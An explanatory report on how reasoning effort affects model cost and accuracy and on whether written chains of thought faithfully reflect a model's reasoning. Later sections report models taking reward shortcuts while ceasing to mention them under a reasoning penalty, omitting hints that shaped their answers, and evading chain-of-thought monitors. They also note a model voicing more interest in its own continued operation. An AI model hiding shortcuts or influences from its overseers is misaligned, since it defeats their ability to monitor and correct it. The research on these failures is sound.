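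On long office tasks, much of the extra cost comes from additional rounds of work. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of such tasks called AA-Briefcase. The table combines costs for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* with times and turns from Artificial Analysis (2026). A turn is one round in which the model writes something and usually calls a tool:

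| Effort | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| xhigh | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| max | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |

From high to max, the number of turns rose by 36% and the cost by 71%, so each turn also became more expensive. The quality of the work improved with effort. On AA-Briefcase, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess, Opus 5 scored 1,470 at medium and 1,720 at max. Under the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer its work at max to its work at medium about 81% of the time.

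### When higher effort costs less

Higher effort usually costs more, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an exception. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two versions of the software around the model. In the Standard version, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over between turns. The Provider Adapter version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

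| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

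In both versions, the max level was the cheapest, probably because a model that misunderstands a game wastes moves, and every move requires another request. Better reasoning on one turn can save the cost of many later ones. ARC Prize observes that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they generally need about as few actions as people do.

Effort made a very large difference to the score with the Standard software. With the Provider Adapter, it made hardly any, because the model solved almost everything even at the lowest level. Preserving the model's reasoning raised the score at low effort from 17.5% to 98.0%, a far larger gain than any change in effort level produced. A model that has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from notes probably needs more reasoning on every turn than one that still has its earlier reasoning.

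With the Standard software, however, Astra scored twice as high at "none" as at "low", even though OpenAI's guide does not list "none" as an option for this model. ARC Prize does not explain the result, but it is a good reason to test the levels instead of assuming that each one beats the one below it.

### Why the returns diminish

Extra reasoning can help only with problems the model hasn't already solved. As effort rises, fewer of these problems remain, and they tend to need the most reasoning.

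A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that with every 1,000 tokens, a model has a fixed chance of finding the solution to a problem it hasn't yet solved. The chance is 30% for an easy problem and 2% for a hard one. Suppose also that it knows the answer to half of a set of factual questions, and that thinking doesn't help with the rest. Its accuracy would be:

| Reasoning tokens | Easy problems | Hard problems | Factual questions |
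|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83% | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 18% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 33% | 50% |
| 40,000 | almost 100% | 55% | 50% |

On the easy problems, nearly all the benefit comes from the first 10,000 tokens. On the hard ones, accuracy is still rising quickly at 40,000 tokens, although the gain per thousand tokens falls from 1.9 points over the first 5,000 to 1.1 points over the last 20,000. A real test mixes problems of many difficulties, so its total score can rise steeply at first and then slowly for a long time.

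If a model has a fixed chance of success per token, the benefit of extra tokens declines exponentially, as DeepSeek assumed when it designed its length penalty. DeepSeek did not test that assumption directly, but its results on MathArena Apex allow a rough check. V4.1-Flash scored 25.3% with an average of 29,100 tokens at effort 25. If its chance of success per token had stayed the same, it would have scored about 58% with the 86,100 tokens it used at effort 100. It scored 65.6%, so on these problems the returns had barely begun to diminish. The check is rough because it treats all the problems as equally hard and uses only average lengths.

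Higher effort also helps on tasks with many steps because small improvements in each step compound. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 98% would raise the chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake from 36% to 67%, while a one-step task would gain only 3 percentage points. Checking intermediate results is therefore especially valuable on long tasks, although it matters less for an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes later.

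Recall is different because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It can help a model use what it knows, for example by ruling out a date that conflicts with another event. But DeepSeek describes performance on knowledge-intensive tasks as "largely determined by pretraining". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, V4.1-Flash at maximum effort answered 36.8% correctly without tools and 63.9% with tools. When a model lacks information, looking it up can help far more than thinking for longer.

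The small gain on GPQA Diamond is harder to interpret. The model already answered about 90% of the questions correctly at effort 25, which left little room for improvement. The remaining questions may require knowledge it doesn't have or contain errors that reasoning can't fix.

### Comparing the same problems

Comparing responses to different problems can mislead, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long wrong answers. Harder problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so long responses can look worse even when the extra reasoning helps.

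Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 95% right, and writes 20,000 tokens on each hard problem and gets 40% right. The longer responses are less accurate, but the extra reasoning may still have helped. If the model had stopped after 2,000 tokens on the hard problems, it might have solved only 5% of them.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty, but it can still mislead. An early mistake may make an attempt longer because the model keeps running into inconsistencies. An attempt that happens to hit on a good idea may be short because it runs into fewer of them.

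In a fair test, the tester has to control the amount of reasoning, as DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis did by choosing the effort level. Even then, the results show the effect of the setting and not of length alone, because the setting may also lead the model to choose a different approach or, in agent tasks, to run more tests. The combined effect is what matters to a customer deciding which level to buy.

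### Problems on which longer reasoning does harm

Early reasoning models often wrote much more than they needed. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models such as Alibaba's QwQ kept producing new solutions to trivial problems, although the first was usually already correct. The extra solutions waste tokens but don't make the answer worse. However, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1's accuracy on a problem was highest within a certain range of reasoning lengths and fell beyond it.

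In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which more reasoning leads to worse results. Standard benchmarks weren't suitable because models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic however long they reasoned. Gema and colleagues also tried tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse. Longer reasoning did little harm on those tasks, which suggests that the failures caused by longer reasoning and those seen in larger models have different causes.

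They therefore built five main tasks of three kinds:

- Counting with distractions. A question asks how many fruits someone has, for instance, but also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code.
- Prediction with misleading features. The model estimates students' grades from facts about their lives, only some of which are useful.
- Logic puzzles in which the model has to keep track of many constraints at once.

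A change in accuracy counted only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With more reasoning, the Claude models of the time became more distracted by irrelevant details. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better but tended to mistake a question for a familiar problem that it resembled. In the grade predictions, some models relied less on sensible features, such as hours of study, and more on weaker ones when they reasoned longer. On the logic puzzles, models had trouble staying focused.

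The study also included 15 safety-related tasks. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own continued operation when it reasoned longer.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained on many competition problems, where every detail usually matters, learns to look for a use for everything in the prompt. A longer chain of thought gives it more chances to find a wrong use. Once the model writes down a bad idea, that idea becomes part of the text it continues from.

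If training contributes to the harm, different training should be able to reduce it. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about sound recordings. The untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated, with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with a chain of thought of only 35 to 40 tokens. The chains in the other studies were much longer, so this result may not apply to them.

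The models of 2026 may still have this problem. In tests, V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra mostly scored higher with more effort. Most of the dips were small, but on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard software, Astra's score fell by half between none and low, then rose at every higher level. However, none of these tests were designed to distract or mislead the model, and Gema and colleagues didn't find harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks in 2025 either. To settle the question, someone would have to run current models at each effort level on problems with distractions and misleading features. Until then, customers whose prompts contain a lot of irrelevant material have particular reason to compare effort levels on their own data.

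### One long attempt or several at once

A customer can also use extra computation to make several attempts at the same problem. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, distinguish four ways to use more computation on an answer: sampling in parallel, searching through a tree of partial solutions, correcting an answer over several turns, and writing a long chain of thought. An effort setting mainly controls the last. Parallel attempts save time because they can all run at once.

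Shortly before o1 appeared, Snell and colleagues (2024) compared parallel and sequential methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They had a Google model either write independent answers to MATH problems or revise its earlier ones. Revising worked best on easier problems, while a mix of revisions and fresh starts worked best on harder ones, probably because the model's first approach was more often completely wrong. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched the accuracy of simple parallel sampling with about a quarter of the computation. Neither method helped much on the hardest problems.

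The best choice also depends on whether anything can tell which attempt is right. Take a problem that a model solves 60% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 75% of the time with 12,000. Three short attempts cost as many tokens as one long one. If they succeed or fail independently, the results are:

| How the customer uses 12,000 tokens | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One long attempt | 75% |
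| Three short attempts, and a program that recognizes a correct answer | 94% |
| Three short attempts, taking the most common answer | 65% to 74% |

The last figure depends on how often wrong attempts agree. If they always give the same wrong answer, they can outvote a correct one, and the chance of ending up with the correct answer is 65%. If they never agree and the customer picks at random when there is no majority, the chance is 74%. In this example, the long attempt is therefore slightly better when the customer has no checker, but the short attempts are much better when there is one.

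In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If the short approach always solves 60% of the problems on a test and never solves the others, repeating it changes nothing. GPT-4o came close to this on competition problems, where 16 attempts at each problem barely improved on one. Voting can even make results worse. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

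By 2026, developers were also training agents to divide up a task, which avoids repeating the same work in every attempt. In DeepSeek's version, a lead agent creates teammates and gives each a job. The agents edit the same copy of the program and message each other, and the lead checks the combined result. During training, the reward depended on success at the task, with a bonus for delegation and communication and a penalty for the time taken by the longest chain of steps that had to run one after another. Splitting up a job reduced the penalty only if the parts could run at the same time.

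DeepSeek compared these teams with single agents under the same time limits. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from scratch, and FrontierSWE v2 contains large software projects. On ProgramBench, DeepSeek counted an attempt as a success if it scored at least 95%, while the FrontierSWE figures are average scores:

| Benchmark | Time limit | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
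| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The teams did better at every time limit tested. On ProgramBench, they gained little in the first hour and much more by the eighth, when they peaked, although DeepSeek tested limits up to 12 hours.

For someone with a deadline, this is good evidence in favor of teams. It is much weaker evidence that teams use tokens more efficiently, because several agents working for eight hours can write far more than one. DeepSeek also calls the results preliminary, and it compared the best team it had observed with the best single agent available. That could bias the comparison toward teams if DeepSeek tried more versions of them. A customer who cares mainly about cost would need a comparison at equal spending, where the money saved on teammates could go toward higher effort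 or a second attempt by the single agent.

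## Whether the written reasoning is the thinking

Customers pay for reasoning tokens because they lead to better answers. Developers also read the tokens to find out how a model reached an answer, and that takes more than a gain in accuracy. It is easy to confuse three claims:

- Writing reasoning tokens improves the answer.
- The content of the text causes the answer, so different content would have led to a different answer.
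- The text truthfully reports how the model reached the answer, including anything that strongly influenced it.

Suppose a model compares two job applicants, writes a page about their experience and recommends one of them. If its recommendations get worse without the page, writing helps. If changing a sentence about experience changes the recommendation, the content matters too. But the model may also have favored one applicant because of their sex and never mentioned it. The page would then have affected the recommendation and still mislead anyone who reads it as an explanation.

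When He and colleagues erased models' written steps, accuracy fell sharply. This is strong evidence for the first claim, but the other two claims need separate tests.

### Computing over dots

In 2022, replacing a model's reasoning with a row of dots gave no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use such filler. They trained small models with 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM, in which the model sees a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 12, 34 and 64 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

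With lists of 12 strings, models that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, while models that wrote dots first were right every time. The network can use each dot's position to add one pair of strings and look for a third that completes it. At the final token, the network only has to check whether there was a match at any position.

The models learned this only with special training, in which half of the examples contained dots and the other half contained the written sum of every pair. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots. In eight of nine runs, dots also failed to help when the written examples contained steps that depended on earlier steps. Filler such as dots suits problems that divide into independent parts, as the theory of fixed-depth circuits predicts.

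Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer, and showed the model a few examples in the same format:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
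| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Brauer and colleagues suppressed the ordinary reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, for the test. When they told it not to reason in words, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts and still became more accurate.

Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the network computes while it processes the dots. One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6. On questions like this, the first number tended to appear in the network's internal state at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer. They recovered 82 to 94% of these hidden intermediate results with a method that doesn't require knowing the correct values.

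To test whether the hidden results affect the answer, researchers copied the internal state at the dots from one question into another. In 13% of cases on the one-fact task, the model gave the answer the copied state implied. Reading the dots alone would not reveal this computation.

However, the network computes differently over dots than over written steps. With dots, the pattern resembled the calculation the model does in a single pass, spread over more positions. When the model wrote out steps, each intermediate value appeared in its internal state right before it wrote that value down. At least on these short problems, writing out the reasoning therefore changes the calculation, rather than just accompanying a hidden one that would have happened anyway.

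### Does the content matter?

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, paraphrased chains of thought and inserted mistakes into them. The models relied heavily on the text in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could solve more of them without writing out the steps.

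Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on reasoning unrelated to the problem. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. For each maze, the standard search algorithm A* produced a trace, a list of the cells it considered and the estimated distances. Some models learned from mazes with their correct paths and traces. Others learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but with traces from other mazes.

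| Training examples | Mazes solved | After further training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The mismatched traces worked at least as well as the correct ones. The difference was larger in a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes with loops. Models with mismatched traces solved 89.1% of these, compared with 56.2% for models with correct traces. Fine-tuning an existing model, Qwen3-8B, gave broadly similar results.

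Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more accurate either. On the cave-like mazes, GRPO raised the correct-trace model's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its successes with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. GRPO rewarded only the path, so an error in the trace did not lower the reward if the path was right.

These experiments show that reasoning text can help even when its content is irrelevant. The mismatched traces may have worked like filler, giving the network more positions in which to compute. But the results do not show that large reasoning models make no use of the text they write. A mismatched trace contains no useful information about the maze, so training pushes the model to solve the maze without it. In the Countdown experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, placeholder text of the same length did not help, while examples of backtracking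 did. The validity test is also strict, since one illegal step makes a whole trace invalid even if the rest is correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether longer traces reflect harder problems. On the kind of maze used in training, the models wrote longer traces for mazes that took A* more steps, but this relationship disappeared on an unfamiliar kind of maze. A long chain of thought may therefore mean that a problem is hard, or only that it is unfamiliar.

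### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought is a truthful report, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. They can ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their written reasoning acknowledged them. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

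Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone favors a certain answer.

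The percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 responses, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. But even the model with the highest acknowledgment rate left out a tenth of the influences that the test could detect.

A model can omit a hint from its written reasoning without intending to deceive. Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer does not reward the model for mentioning the hint. Young notes that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned rewards, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The type of hint may also matter. In another experiment Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

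Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one of its explanations must support a wrong answer, and a general preference for "yes" may have determined both answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions of this kind and finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

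### When a task is too hard to do without the text

Hint tests mostly use questions that a model can answer without reasoning. The model may have settled on the hinted option before it wrote anything, in which case the chain of thought only justifies a choice already made. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that such failures say little about harder tasks. If a model can't reach the result without writing out the steps, the steps have to be in the text, where a monitor can find them. (A monitor is a person or program that reads the reasoning to look for misbehavior.)

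Their experiments supported this, with perfect or nearly perfect detection. Other researchers have found that monitors catch cheating on programming tasks very reliably.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found an exception. They had four open models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, do difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it.

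Researchers measured the influence of one fact, such as the patient's sex, by removing it from the record and comparing the results over many attempts. If a model gets a diagnosis right in 50% of attempts with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses made with the fact must have depended on it, because (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and an entry labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model could not have made these diagnoses without those influences, but its chains of thought almost never mentioned them.

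The model might have reasoned about the other facts in writing and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the fact and added it to the record once the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the written reasoning, perhaps by shifting many small judgments, even though that reasoning was not an accurate account of what had shaped the diagnosis.

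Bürger and colleagues partly accept the argument by Emmons and colleagues. They expect monitoring to work when a behavior requires many consecutive steps devoted to it, such as planning how to get around a security measure. But a bias that slightly affects every step may never need to be written out. Their models were small and their tasks harmless, so both predictions still need testing on the most capable systems.

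### What happened when Google penalized the reasoning

A developer that finds a model writing about cheating might want to penalize such text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because its penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that works only on the test cases.

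Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by more than half, but the solutions contained more signs of shortcuts than before. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was behaving better.

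Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in two attempts at a task but mentions it in only one. If the penalty falls on that attempt, it has the lower advantage, and training makes the mention less likely. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the second option doesn't reduce its reward.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of training any model Google released, so the size of the effect may be different in released models. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

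Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model on a benchmark called CoTControl, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model that can easily change what it writes while solving a problem should also be able to leave things out of its reasoning text more easily.

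### Why vendors show summaries

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly because it wanted to monitor it. The company argued that the reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the model can write freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things a company would not want to show its customers. The vendor can show them a summary instead and leave the original unchanged.

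The Google run supports this argument because it shows that training the text to look better can make it less informative. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage. A rival could train its own models on any reasoning that a vendor published.

The drawback is that customers can't check the reasoning themselves. Even if the raw text is faithful, the summary may omit the sentence that matters. Young's results suggest how much a reader can miss by seeing only part of the output. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, but the answers are also much shorter and omit most of the reasoning. Outside researchers who want the full text have to use open models, as Young, Brauer and Bürger all did.

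A higher effort setting gives a developer more reasoning to examine, and at low effort some models skip reasoning altogether. But longer reasoning is not necessarily more truthful. In the Anthropic study, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it. Harder questions may explain both the extra length and the omissions, so a better test would put the same hints in the same questions at every effort level. A customer who sees only a summary would learn little from the extra reasoning.

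### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another objection to the word "thinking" is that the models fail at problems that real reasoning should solve. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested this with four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river.

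The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were ahead. On hard ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the reasoning models could solve harder puzzles before this happened. InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that near this point the reasoning models also began to reason less, even though the puzzles were getting harder.

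Alex Lawsen and a coauthor replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. They objected that some of the puzzles had no solution, so failing to solve them was not a mistake, and that long solutions ran into limits on output. They also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but follows a simple repeating rule. In their view, the issue is whether evaluations can distinguish a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer.

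The number of moves can produce a collapse by itself. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never repairs a mistake:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% |

Adding five disks cuts accuracy from 88% to 2%, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. A model that stops early may have "given up", as Apple's results seem to suggest, or it may have stopped because the full list of moves would not fit.

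When critics let models write a program to generate the moves, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds*. This shows that the models could produce a correct method, although the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and running a program is different from carrying out the steps. Apple's study remains good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a long, exact procedure in text alone.

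The collapse is much weaker evidence that the models were not reasoning. As the AI researcher Gary Marcus has pointed out, most people can't solve the puzzle with eight disks either, and few would say that those people can't think. The collapse also doesn't seem to mark a permanent limit. GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved, solved almost all of ARC-AGI-3, whose games also require long sequences of moves, though this doesn't show how it would do on Apple's puzzles.

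### What "thinking" can mean

Valmeekam and colleagues make a strong case against calling the text "thinking," because the word suggests that the text means the same thing to the model as to the reader, and nobody has established that. Readers see a phrase like "aha" and imagine a sudden insight, but the maze models benefited just as much from text about the wrong maze. A humanlike style, which DeepSeek chose deliberately for R1, makes this mistake easier.

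The best argument for calling the text "thinking" is that it does much of what thinking does for a person. It holds intermediate results, lets the model find and correct its mistakes, and usually gets longer when a familiar kind of problem gets harder. Without it, the model fails at many problems it could otherwise solve. The text leaves out some of what influenced the answer, but people also leave things out when they explain their decisions. These omissions are a reason to doubt the explanation, but they don't show that no thinking took place.

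Much of the disagreement comes from using "thinking" for both a process and the written record of it. If thinking means working toward an answer through intermediate results, then reasoning models do it, and some models can do a little of it with a row of dots in place of written reasoning. In this sense, the written reasoning is part of the thinking, and the rest happens in the network's internal state. The hint and diagnosis experiments show that the text is not a complete and truthful transcript of that process. Neither use of the word implies that the model has conscious experience, which these experiments did not test.

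When a model writes "wait, that can't be right" and then changes its answer, a reader can reasonably suspect that the sentence helped cause the change, and can test this by removing the sentence. The sentence alone doesn't show what else contributed.
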